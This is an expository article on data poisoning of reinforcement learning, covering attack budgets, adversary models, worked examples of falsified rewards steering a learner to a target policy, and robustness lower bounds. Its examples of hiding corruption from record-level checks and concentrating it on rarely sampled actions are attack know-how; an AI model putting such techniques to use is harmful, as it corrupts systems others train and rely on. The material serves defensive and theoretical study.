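# Data poisoning of offline and episodic reinforcement learning: what attack budgets can and cannot achieve

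## Reinforcement learning from episodes and from stored data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine learning system's training data to change what the system does afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the system, called the learner or agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take in which circumstances. Its data are records of actions and what followed them, and an adversary who falsifies some of these records may change the behaviour the learner acquires. Researchers have tried to establish, by proof and by experiment, how much tampering a given change requires and which changes no limited amount of tampering can bring about. Their theorems use a small set of terms, most of which predate the study of attacks.

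### Values and the Bellman backup

The standard model of the learner's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in a state s, the learner chooses an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) depend only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the learner takes H actions, where H is the horizon, then the environment resets and a new episode begins. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this version in a form that later work on poisoning adopts.

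A policy π assigns an action to every state at every step of the episode. Its value Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the learner is in state s at step h and follows π. The action-value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from the same state if the learner takes action a at step h and follows π afterwards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no value exceeds H.

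For the best policy the two quantities obey a simple recursion, the Bellman optimality equation:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), with Vₕ(s) = maxₐ Qₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states and the value after the final step is zero. Computing the left side from the right is a Bellman backup. Someone who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can start at the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, and back the values up one step at a time. The procedure, backward induction, has a long history: *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1913.

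In a small example, an agent is in one of two places, west or east, and can stay or move at each of two steps (H = 2). Moving from west to east succeeds with probability 0.8, and moving from east to west always succeeds.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q₂ | Q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Stay | 0.5 | West | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| West | Move | 0.2 | East (0.8) or west (0.2) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
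| East | Stay | 1.0 | East | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| East | Move | 0.1 | West | 0.1 | 0.6 |

At the second and last step, the action-values equal the rewards, so V₂ is 0.5 in the west and 1.0 in the east. One backup then gives the action-values at the first step. In the west, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and moving is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. The best policy therefore moves at the first step, although moving gives a smaller immediate reward, and stays at the second step in either state. Computing the values in this way performs what *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls credit assignment, which means recognising which of several actions made a policy good or bad.

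An MDP like this one, with a finite number of states S and actions A, is called tabular because a table can hold every value. The learner has to estimate the rewards and transitions from data, which it can get in two ways.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the field by its use of previously collected data with no further collection. This approach is attractive in medicine and driving, where doctors and drivers constantly generate records and letting an untrained system experiment could kill people.

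*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models the dataset as N tuples (s, a, r, s′), each recording one step. An unknown experimenter draws the state and action from a data-collecting distribution ν, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state. This formulation recurs in the theory of offline poisoning. It treats the tuples as independent draws, a simplification that makes the proofs tractable, whereas real logs more often contain whole episodes, in which each step starts from the state the previous step led to.

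The distribution ν strongly affects the data's coverage, which is how well they sample the states and actions that matter. Suppose that N is 1,000 and one tuple in ten records a move from the west. About 100 records then bear on the probability that the move succeeds, and the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04. Ending up east rather than west is worth 0.5 at the second step, so the value of moving has an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.1 advantage of moving over staying. With only four such records, the uncertainty would be about 0.1, as large as the advantage itself.

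The measure of success is suboptimality, the expected reward per episode that the learned policy forgoes relative to a comparison policy π̃:

SubOpt(π, π̃) = E[V₁^π̃(s) − V₁^π(s)],

where the expectation is over starting states. If every episode starts in the west and the learner settles on staying put throughout, its suboptimality against the best policy is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues allow any comparison policy, the optimal one or another. This is sensible for stored data, which may say a lot about how a competent doctor acts and almost nothing about some better treatment that nobody tried.

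### Learning over repeated episodes

In online learning the learner gathers its data by acting. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as trial and error in real time, with a standing conflict between exploring the unknown and profiting from what past episodes have taught. The learner plays T episodes and may change its policy after each. Its regret adds up the suboptimality of every policy it used:

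Regret(T) = Σₜ [V₁^π⋆(sₜ) − V₁^πₜ(sₜ)],

where π⋆ is the optimal policy, πₜ the policy used in episode t and sₜ the state in which that episode starts. Mistakes made while learning count, which they do not in the offline case.

A learner that never improved would have the same regret in every episode, so its total regret would grow in proportion to T. Regret of order √T is good because the average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero, at a rate of order 1/√T. Researchers call any learner whose total regret grows more slowly than T a no-regret learner. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rate for tabular problems as the smaller of √(SAH³T) and HT, up to logarithmic factors. HT is the trivial bound, since the regret in one episode is at most H. The √(SAH³T) term matches, again up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that Jin and colleagues report, so no algorithm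 can improve on √T growth across all such environments.

In the two-place example, S, A and H are all 2, so the rate is √(32T), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 566 after 10,000 episodes and 5,660 after a million, so the average loss per episode falls from 0.057 to 0.0057. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an algorithm with regret below order T will eventually learn the optimal policy, but this can take a long time. A no-regret learner may keep making mistakes forever, though less and less often. An episode in which the agent starts in the west and stays there at the first step adds at least 0.1 to the regret, so a regret of 566 allows up to about 5,660 such episodes among the first 10,000. A regret of 5,660 allows up to about 56,600 among a million, which is under 6 per cent.

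√T regret is hard to reach because the learner has to explore. Choosing actions uniformly at random is inadequate because the chance of finding a good sequence of H actions falls exponentially with H. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that the regret of this approach is exponential in the horizon. Successful algorithms explore more selectively, often by adding to each estimated value a bonus that is larger where there is less data. The learner then tries uncertain actions until they turn out to give poor results.

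Here T counts episodes. Jin and colleagues use T for the total number of steps, which is H times the number of episodes, so their bounds appear below rewritten in terms of episodes.

### From tables to features

A table is useless when the states are, say, camera images, because the learner will hardly ever meet the same state twice. The linear MDP is the most studied way round this. It supposes a known feature map φ that describes each state and action by d numbers, and it requires rewards and transitions to be linear in them:

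r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where the learner knows neither the vector θ nor the vectors μ(s′), and both may differ from step to step. The features themselves can be as elaborate as one likes. It follows that the action-values of every policy are linear in φ too, so the learner has to estimate only d weights per step, however many states there are.

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so d = SA. In the example, d is 4, θ is the list of rewards (0.5, 0.2, 1.0, 0.1), and the weights for the first step are the last column of the table. Because every tabular MDP is linear, a theorem about linear MDPs also holds for tabular ones with d replaced by SA, and a tabular MDP can serve as a counterexample to a general claim about linear MDPs.

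Online and offline learners in this setting commonly use least-squares value iteration. The algorithm works back from the last step. At each step, it gives every recorded tuple a target equal to the observed reward plus the largest estimated action-value in the observed next state, then fits a linear function of φ to the targets. In the tabular case, the fit averages the targets for each state-action pair, apart from a small regularising term. This is a Bellman backup with data in place of the true model. Jin and colleagues add an exploration bonus and prove a regret bound of order √(d³H⁴T), up to logarithms, that does not depend on the number of states. For a tabular problem, this bound is weaker than the best tabular rate because S and A enter through d³.

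Real environments are rarely exactly linear. If the true transitions lie within a distance ζ of a linear model, the guarantee of Jin and colleagues has an extra term of order ζdH²T. Because this term grows in proportion to T, the guarantee still bounds the average loss but no longer implies that it approaches zero.

### What a poisoner alters

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies the inputs to a model that is already trained. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the adversary plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later presents the trigger to the trained model. For reinforcement learning, *Constrained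 Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates training-time from test-time attacks, and its training-time category includes tampering with rewards, the environment, and observations or actions.

The two kinds of attack can do equal damage in a single episode. Suppose an agent with the optimal policy starts in the west, and an adversary makes its sensor report "east". The policy prescribes staying in the east, so the agent stays in the west and collects 1.0 over the episode instead of 1.1. The loss stops when the adversary leaves. If a poisoner instead gets the agent to learn that staying in the west is best, the agent loses the same 0.1 in every episode that starts there, and the poisoner need not be present for any of them.

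An attacker can poison offline reinforcement learning by contributing to a dataset. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practice of open sharing, in which anyone can publish records of experience and developers train on them to save the expense of collecting their own. The attacker is a malicious provider or processor of such data, who needs no knowledge of robotics or vehicle dynamics but can train an agent in advance to get a rough idea of what the victim will learn. This attacker acts once, before learning begins. Zhang and colleagues also let the adversary inspect the clean tuples before deciding which to replace. This assumption is cautious because a contributor who sees only part of the data can do no more than one who sees all of it.

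The other way is to intercept what passes between the learner and its environment. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call this adversary a man in the middle. At each step, the learner selects an action, the adversary may substitute another, and the environment returns a reward and a next state for the action it receives. The adversary may then add an amount to the reward before passing it on, and the learner attributes the result to the action it originally chose. If the agent in the west chooses to move and the adversary makes it stay, the learner records a move that gave a reward of 0.5 and left it in the west. Rangi and colleagues give the examples of poachers who falsify the feedback to drones patrolling a conservation area and a competitor who interferes with a recommender system. Aguilar Escamilla,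 Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an adversary who alters only rewards, and give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example.

An interceptor can choose each alteration based on everything that has happened so far. A false reward in an early episode also affects which actions the learner tries next, and therefore which data it collects. In both the episodic and stored-data settings, regret and suboptimality are calculated from the true rewards, even when the learner receives altered ones.

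### How a false reward travels backwards

In a problem with several steps, the backup carries the error from a false reward to earlier steps, whereas in a single-step problem the error affects only the action to which the reward is attached. Suppose a contributor alters the records of staying in the east so that their average reward is 0.7 rather than 1.0. Staying remains the action with the highest estimated value in the east, so the policy there does not change. But the estimate of V₂ in the east is now 0.7, and the first-step value of moving from the west becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This is below the 1.0 for staying, so the learner stays in the west. Any average below 0.875 would have had the same effect. The contributor has changed the decision in the west by altering only records from the east, so someone who checked every record from the west would find nothing wrong.

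The backup reduced the error from 0.3 to 0.24 because the move succeeds only four times in five. In a longer episode, the error reaches every earlier step from which the agent is likely enough to reach the falsified state. Much experimental work replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay. Errors still spread to earlier steps, but shrink by a factor of γ at each step. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an error of size e in the value of a late state contributes γᵏe to the estimate k steps earlier. Errors introduced at different steps can also add up. Zhang and colleagues use a classic result that value iteration on a linear MDP yields a policy whose suboptimality is at most 2H times the largest error in any single backup. In the example, this bound allows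 a loss of 1.2, far more than the actual loss of 0.1, but it includes the factor H because every step of the episode can contribute its own error.

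## How an attack budget is measured

Every theorem about poisoning limits the adversary, because an adversary who may rewrite all the data can teach the learner anything. Researchers measure this limit, called the attack budget, as the number of altered records or episodes, or as the total size of the alterations. An attack that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### Counting records and episodes

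The usual budget for a fixed dataset is ε, the fraction of the data that the adversary may corrupt. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary replace any εN of the N tuples with arbitrary ones, so an ε of 0.1 permits 1,000 false tuples in a dataset of 10,000. They adapted this contamination model from robust statistics, where it goes back to Huber's work in the 1960s. The budget limits how many tuples the adversary changes, regardless of how much it changes them. Changing a reward from 0.5 to 0.6 uses as much of the budget as changing it to a million, and the adversary can also replace the state, action and next state in the same tuple without using any more.

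This count suits an adversary who edits a finished dataset. It works less well when the adversary interferes during collection. An adversary who diverts the agent at the third of ten steps acts only once, but the records from the third to the tenth may all differ from those of an undisturbed run. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They therefore measure how far the adversary changed the rewards and transitions at each recorded state and action, rather than comparing the records.

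Work on online learning often measures the budget in episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) allows the adversary to replace the entire MDP in some episodes and defines the budget as the number of such episodes, so a slight change to one reward uses as much of the budget as a wholly new environment. The budget in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is again a fraction ε, but of episodes, whereas the same group's ε for offline data is a fraction of tuples. Some certificates for trained policies also measure the budget in whole trajectories.

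The fraction of tuples altered and the fraction of episodes affected can differ by a factor of up to the horizon H. If an adversary alters a fraction ε of the tuples, the altered tuples lie in at least a fraction ε of the episodes and at most a fraction Hε, or all of them if Hε is 1 or more. With 1,000 steps per episode, an adversary can reach every episode by altering one tuple in a thousand.

*UBA-ORL* (2026), an experimental study of backdoor attacks on offline reinforcement learning, states its budget as a percentage but allocates it in whole episodes. The total is at most 10 per cent in five of the six combinations of task and learning algorithm, and 15 per cent in the sixth. The budget has two components, and the split between them also varies across combinations, so attacks with the same total can differ.

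### Adding up the size of the changes

The other family of budgets takes account of how much the adversary changes. The simplest member is a cap on each alteration. A cap alone leaves the total free to grow in proportion to time: at 0.1 per step, an adversary can add up to 1,000 over 10,000 steps. The misspecification that Jin and colleagues allow in a linear MDP is a limit of this type. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, use both a cap and a total. Their adversary may change each reward by at most 1 and all rewards together by at most C. (A bandit is a decision problem with a single step per round, and in a linear bandit the reward is linear in d known features of the action.)

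For an interceptor, the natural total is the realised cost, which counts only the alterations that the learner actually received. If δₜ,ₕ is the amount the adversary added to the reward at step h of episode t, Rangi and colleagues define the cost as

Realised cost = Σₜ Σₕ |δₜ,ₕ| + (number of steps at which the adversary substituted another action).

The first term measures changes to rewards, in units of reward, and the second counts substituted actions, so their sum depends on the scale of the rewards. Each substituted action adds 1 to the sum, however much it affects the episode. A planned change to a reward adds nothing if the learner never takes the action concerned.

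Worst-case corruption charges for such intentions too. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman operator 𝒯, where (𝒯V)(s, a) is the result of a Bellman backup from next-step values V. Let 𝒯ₜ be the same operator with the altered rewards and transitions of episode t. The corruption in that episode is the largest difference the alteration could make to a single backup,

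cₜ = max |(𝒯V)(s, a) − (𝒯ₜV)(s, a)|,

where the maximum is over all states, all actions and all value functions V between 0 and H. Wei and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1/H and multiply the difference by H, which gives the same number. They then combine the episodes in two ways:

Cᵃ = Σₜ cₜ, Cʳ = √(T · Σₜ cₜ²).

Cᵃ is T times the arithmetic mean of the cₜ, and Cʳ is T times their root mean square. They are equal if the adversary corrupts every episode by the same amount, and otherwise Cʳ is larger. If the adversary corrupts 100 of 10,000 episodes by 1 each, Cᵃ is 100 and Cʳ is 1,000. Cʳ is at most T times the largest cₜ, which links the theory of corruption to the theory of misspecified models, where bounds commonly take that form. Below, C without a superscript means Cᵃ unless stated otherwise.

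Measuring an attack by how much it changes the Bellman operator puts changes to rewards and transitions on the same scale. Lowering a reward by 0.5 counts as 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last ten steps, the values of two possible next states can differ by as much as 10. Lowering the probability that a move succeeds from 0.8 to 0.6 can then count as up to 0.2 × 10 = 2, while falsifying one reward can count as at most 1.

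Other papers measure the same change differently. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) keeps separate totals for rewards and transitions. For transitions, it adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities, here 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. It also sums the largest change at each step of an episode, whereas Wei and colleagues take a single maximum. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest proportional change in probability at the state and action visited. The probability of failure has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, so the corruption is 1. Under this measure, making a rare event common uses a lot of the budget, and the adversary is not allowed to produce a next state that was impossible before.

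Some experimental attacks add up changes differently. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces strict local limits with one global L2 budget, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Ten changes of 0.1 then total about 0.32, whereas one change of 1 totals 1. The sum of absolute changes would be 1 in both cases, so an L2 budget favours an attacker who spreads small changes over many records. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives two numbers, a budget B and the fraction of steps poisoned, which is 0.4 in its comparison of budgets.

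### What the adversary may alter, see and know

An adversary can do more with the same budget if it can alter more parts of the recorded data. In Zhang and colleagues' offline paper, the adversary can rewrite whole tuples. In the policy-gradient paper by Zhang and colleagues, it can replace the reward and the next state but not the learner's own state or action. Ye and colleagues' model-based paper treats the rewards as known and lets the adversary alter only the transitions. Rangi and colleagues let the adversary change rewards and substitute actions. Substituting actions gives it less power than controlling the transitions freely, because the environment still responds as it would to some real action. These differences can determine whether an attack is possible at all. When rewards must stay within their legal range, Rangi and colleagues find environments in which neither false rewards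 alone nor substituted actions alone can impose a particular policy.

An attack model must also specify the range of false rewards the adversary may report. In a bounded setting, a false reward must lie between 0 and 1, like a true one, so the adversary can lower a reward of 0.9 by up to 0.9 but a reward of 0.1 by only 0.1. In an unbounded setting, it can report a reward of minus 50. An attack that relies on such extreme rewards needs a learner that uses them unaltered. Wei and colleagues note that a learner who knows the range of true rewards can project an implausible reward back to the edge of that range, and Di and Gu find that this kind of clipping affects their regret bound only through constants.

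A strong adversary chooses its alteration after seeing the learner's action, while a weak adversary chooses before. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how alterations count against the budget. A strong adversary could list in advance the alteration it would make for each possible action, then make only the one for the action taken. Counting only that alteration gives the realised measure. A weak adversary must set a limit that holds whatever the learner does, so the largest alteration on the list counts, which gives the worst-case measure.

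Di and Gu explain why an adversary benefits from seeing the action before it corrupts the reward. Many bandit algorithms estimate the value of an action by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If the probability is 0.01, one unit of false reward shifts the estimate by 100. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the rare action before using its budget. A weak adversary uses budget in every round in which it plans a falsification, and the action does not occur in 99 rounds out of 100, so the average shift per unit is only 1. For linear bandits with d features, Liu and colleagues report lower bounds in which the unavoidable extra regret is of order d times the realised corruption, or √d times the worst-case corruption. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, the extra regret is 100 per unit of realised corruption and 10 per unit of worst-case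 corruption.

The advantage depends on the learner's randomization. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict the action and plan an alteration for that action alone. The largest alteration it plans is then the one it carries out, so the two measures are equal. Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve the √d rate.

In episodic problems, an adversary may commit to its corruption at different times. Wei and colleagues let it use only information from past episodes. Lykouris and colleagues also let it see the randomised policy for the coming episode, but not the random draws. In the policy-gradient paper, the adversary sees the action, the true reward and the true next state before it decides. Chen and colleagues study a "non-cheated" adversary, which commits before it sees the learner's chosen policy, and a "cheated" one, which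 may wait for each action. They measure both adversaries' corruption by the largest change over all states and actions, even though the cheated one can see the action taken.

Finally, adversaries differ in whether they know the environment and the learning algorithm. Rangi and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows the MDP and black-box if it doesn't. The only thing their black-box attacker needs to know about the algorithm is that its regret without an attack is of order √T. The adversary in the policy-gradient paper knows both the MDP and the algorithm.

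These choices affect how far a result extends. A guarantee against one adversary also holds against any adversary with the same budget who can alter, see and know less. If an attack works for an adversary who knows little, it also works for one who knows more. The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues for offline data assumes only an adversary who falsifies rewards and knows the data-collecting distribution, so it also holds for the much stronger adversaries their definition permits.

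### Lowering the reward or imposing a policy

An attacker may want the learner to perform badly without caring which bad policy it learns. The attack's success is then measured by the suboptimality of the learned policy or, in online learning, by the regret. Zhang et al. and Wei et al. measure damage this way.

Other attackers want the learner to adopt a particular target policy π†. Rangi and colleagues require the altered feedback to make π† appear to have a higher value, at every state and step, than any policy that chooses a different action there. A learner that is good at maximising reward will then settle on π† because it appears to be the best policy. The attack therefore relies on the learner being competent, and it would not work on a learner that ignored its feedback.

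A defence against one of these aims may not protect against the other. In the two-place example of the previous section, suppose the attacker's target policy π† is for an agent that starts in the west to stay there throughout. If the agent always follows π†, it loses 0.1 per episode, or 100 over 1,000 episodes. A defence that guarantees a regret of at most 200 does not rule this out, and one that guarantees at most 50 still allows the agent to follow π† in half of the episodes. A proof that nobody can impose a particular π† does not limit the damage either, because another policy with the same loss may be easier to impose.

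### The same attacks in different units

Suppose a learner experiences 1,000 episodes of ten steps each, or 10,000 tuples, and every falsification lowers one reward by 0.5. One attack falsifies one reward in each episode, at a fixed step. A second falsifies all ten rewards in each of 100 episodes. In a third, an interceptor lowers the reward whenever the learner takes a certain unwanted action, which the learner does once in each of 30 episodes and never in the rest.

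| Measure | One reward in every episode | Ten rewards in each of 100 episodes | Only after the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tuples | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Episodes containing an altered tuple | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) | 30 (3%) |
| Episodes with an altered MDP | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest change to one reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realised cost | 500 | 500 | 15 |
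| Cᵃ (Wei and colleagues) | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Cʳ (Wei and colleagues) | 500 | 158 | 500 |
| Reward corruption (Chen and colleagues) | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

The first two attacks corrupt the same fraction of tuples and have the same realised cost, but an algorithm guaranteed to withstand corruption in 10 per cent of episodes is protected against only the second attack. If each false reward were off by 0.01 instead of 0.5, the first three rows would not change, but the first attack's realised cost would fall from 500 to 10.

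The third attack shows how far apart the realised cost and C can be. The interceptor was ready to falsify a reward in every episode, so Cᵃ is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, but the learner gave it only 30 chances to do so, so the realised cost is 0.5 × 30 = 15. A guarantee that holds for Cᵃ up to 100 does not cover this attack, even though its realised cost is only 15. It does cover the second attack, whose realised cost is 500. Neither number is an upper bound on the other. This is why theorems about successful attacks and theorems about robust learners can seem to contradict each other when both are right.

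Papers use the same symbols for different quantities, which hides some of these differences. C is a number of episodes for Lykouris and colleagues, a realised total for Di and Gu, and a worst-case total for Wei and colleagues. Chen and colleagues use Cʳ for the total corruption of rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use T for the number of steps, while some others use it for the number of episodes. In this example, √T is 100 if T counts steps and about 32 if it counts episodes, so a budget "of order √T" differs by a factor of about three.

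Converting cumulative corruption into a corrupted fraction can understate the share of tuples altered. Ye and colleagues' offline paper makes this conversion by dividing by the number of tuples, which is exact if every corrupted tuple contributes a full unit. The paper also scales rewards so that an episode earns at most 1, which turns a change of 0.5 in a ten-step episode into 0.05. For the first attack in the table, the cumulative corruption is then 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.5 per cent, although the adversary altered 10 per cent of the tuples.

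## The error a corrupted fraction of the data forces on any learner

An adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the tuples in a dataset can force an error on every learner, and collecting more tuples does not remove it. In their paper on offline data, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any data-collecting distribution ν, there are a linear MDP and a way of corrupting the data that make the learned policy worse than the optimal one by at least order Hdε, with probability at least 1/4. This holds even if the algorithm knows ε, has unlimited computing time, and chooses ν itself before it knows anything about the environment. The adversary needs to falsify only rewards.

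### Two environments with the same data

The proof uses tabular MDPs, where d = SA. In the simplest case there is a single state with 50 actions, an episode lasts one step, and every reward is 0 or 1. The dataset has 10,000 tuples and ε is 1 per cent, so the adversary may alter 100 of them. Since the tuples are divided among 50 actions, some action, called the rare action here, appears in at most 200 of them. Another action, the reference action, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25, and the remaining 48 always give 0. The rare action also always gives 0 in environment M, but in environment M′ it gives 1 with probability 0.5.

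| | M | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward of the reference action | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True mean reward of the rare action | 0 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary does | Nothing | Changes about 100 rewards from 1 to 0 |
| Recorded mean reward of the rare action | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from choosing the reference action | 0 | 0.25 |
| Loss from choosing the rare action | 0.25 | 0 |

In M′, about 100 of the rare action's 200 tuples contain a reward of 1, and the adversary has just enough budget to erase all of those rewards. The corrupted dataset then looks like an honest one from M. No outlier filter or robust average can help, because the false tuples are identical to genuine tuples from M. The learner must therefore use the same policy in both environments. If it always chooses the same action, it loses 0.25 in one of them. If it chooses each action half of the time, it loses 0.125 in both, and no policy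 has a smaller worst-case loss.

The rarest state-action pair makes up at most 1/(SA) of the data, so a budget of ε can falsify a fraction SAε of its tuples and move its mean reward by the same amount. The loss is SAε/2 for a learner that commits to one action and SAε/4 for one that mixes actions optimally.

The probability of 1/4 comes from two conditions that depend on chance. The rare action must have at most 200 tuples, and at most 100 of its rewards can be 1. Each condition holds with probability at least one half, and the proof multiplies the two probabilities. A slightly weaker attack succeeds almost every time. If the rare action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 in M′ and the reference action does so with probability 0.2, the adversary has to erase about 80 rewards and has a budget of 100. The forced loss then falls only from 0.25 to 0.2.

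With a million tuples, the rare action has 20,000 and the adversary may alter 10,000, so the fractions are the same as before. A larger dataset reduces sampling error but not this loss. Designing the data collection does not help either. The learner does best with an even spread, since any other gives some action fewer than 200 tuples in the smaller dataset. If an action had 100 tuples or fewer, the adversary could rewrite everything recorded about it.

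The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every MDP, and it may not apply to a learner with outside knowledge. Here, twenty records of the rare action from a trusted source would be enough to rule out M′ if they all showed a reward of 0, since the chance of that in M′ is about one in a million. A learner that knew beforehand that no action has a mean reward above 0.3 could rule out M′ without any further data.

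### How the horizon multiplies the loss

The factor H arises when the agent can repeat the misjudged action. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states as a tree, and the agent starts at the root. In each state above the lowest level, half of the actions move the agent down one level and the other half keep it in place. In the lowest states, called leaves, every action keeps the agent in place. The reward function is the same at every step, so an agent at a leaf can collect the same reward at each remaining step.

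Suppose the 50 pairs come from five states, a root and four leaves, with ten actions each, and episodes last 20 steps. The rare action belongs to one leaf and the reference action to another. The agent takes one step to reach a leaf and then repeats its chosen action 19 times. A wrong choice therefore loses 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 instead of 0.25, and even the best mixture loses about 2.4. The optimal policy in M′ earns 9.5 per episode, so falsifying 1 per cent of the tuples can make a learner that commits to one action lose half of what it could have earned.

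For larger trees, the proof requires that S be at most (A/2) to the power H/2. The tree then has at most about H/2 levels, so at least about half the episode remains when the agent reaches a leaf. The agent must also be able to repeat the rare pair, because an action that leads down the tree yields reward only once. In the example, 45 of the 50 pairs are repeatable, so the least sampled of these has at most 1/45 of the data. In any such tree, at least half of all pairs are repeatable, so this restriction weakens the lower bound by at most a constant factor.

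### Why the dimension appears

In robust statistics, the corresponding errors often do not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with robust supervised learning and with robust mean estimation (estimating a distribution's mean from partly corrupted samples). They attribute the difference to the number of separate estimation problems that share the same data.

Suppose a hospital measures 50 quantities in each of 10,000 patients, and someone falsifies the records of 100 patients. Each of the 50 averages then uses 10,000 records, of which 1 per cent are false. If the hospital instead measures only one quantity per patient, each average uses 200 records, and the same person can put all 100 false records into one average, making half of its records false. A tabular dataset is like the second case because each tuple gives the reward of only one state-action pair. An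 adversary who concentrates on one of d pairs raises its corrupted fraction from ε to dε.

An attacker can also concentrate corruption this way in supervised learning, but it usually does less damage. An error of 0.5 on 2 per cent of inputs adds only 0.01 to a predictor's average error if future inputs resemble the training data. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which states and actions occur, so an agent that has wrongly learned to prefer the action that was rare in the dataset will take it whenever it can.

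When d is at least 1/ε, the adversary can replace every tuple for the rarest pair. For ε = 1 per cent this happens at d = 100, the size of a table with 20 states and 5 actions. The forced loss is then of order H, as is the largest possible loss, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is fundamentally impossible in this range. With 1,000 pairs, corrupting one tuple in a thousand is enough. This severely limits worst-case guarantees for practical problems with large feature vectors, though the loss in a particular environment may be far smaller than in the tree. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether easier tasks avoid the dependence on d, such as offline policy evaluation, which only estimates the value of a given policy, and imitation learning, which copies demonstrated behaviour.

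### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues first study how close an algorithm can come to this limit on datasets with uniform coverage. Uniform coverage means that the matrix Σ_ν, the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ over the data-collecting distribution, has a smallest eigenvalue of at least some ξ > 0. In the tabular case, this matrix is diagonal and its entries are each state-action pair's share of the data, so ξ is the share of the rarest pair. In a linear MDP, ξ measures how much data there is in the least sampled direction of feature space. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d.

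Their algorithm works back from the last step in the same way as ordinary least-squares value iteration, but it first splits the dataset at random into H parts of N/H tuples and uses a different part for each step. At step h, a robust regression method fits a weight vector ŵₕ to the usual targets, the recorded rewards plus the estimated values of the next states. The algorithm then clips each estimated action-value φ(s, a) · ŵₕ to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the range of possible values, and the learned policy chooses the action with the largest result. (The general version also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before clipping, which is zero under uniform coverage.)

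The important change is the robust regression. Ordinary least squares gives every tuple a say in proportion to how far its target lies from the others, so a single false reward of a million could ruin the fit. Zhang and colleagues do not prescribe a particular replacement. They assume a method, which they call an oracle, whose error from N′ tuples satisfies

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ c · (γ√(poly(d)/N′)/ξ + γε/ξ),

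where w* is the correct weight vector, γ bounds the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, poly(d) is a polynomial in d, and c depends only on the permitted failure probability. Methods with guarantees of this kind exist in robust statistics. The first term is sampling error and vanishes as data accumulate, while the second is the effect of corruption and does not. Its form is easy to see in a table: if a pair has a share ξ of the tuples, a budget of ε can falsify a fraction of about ε/ξ of them.

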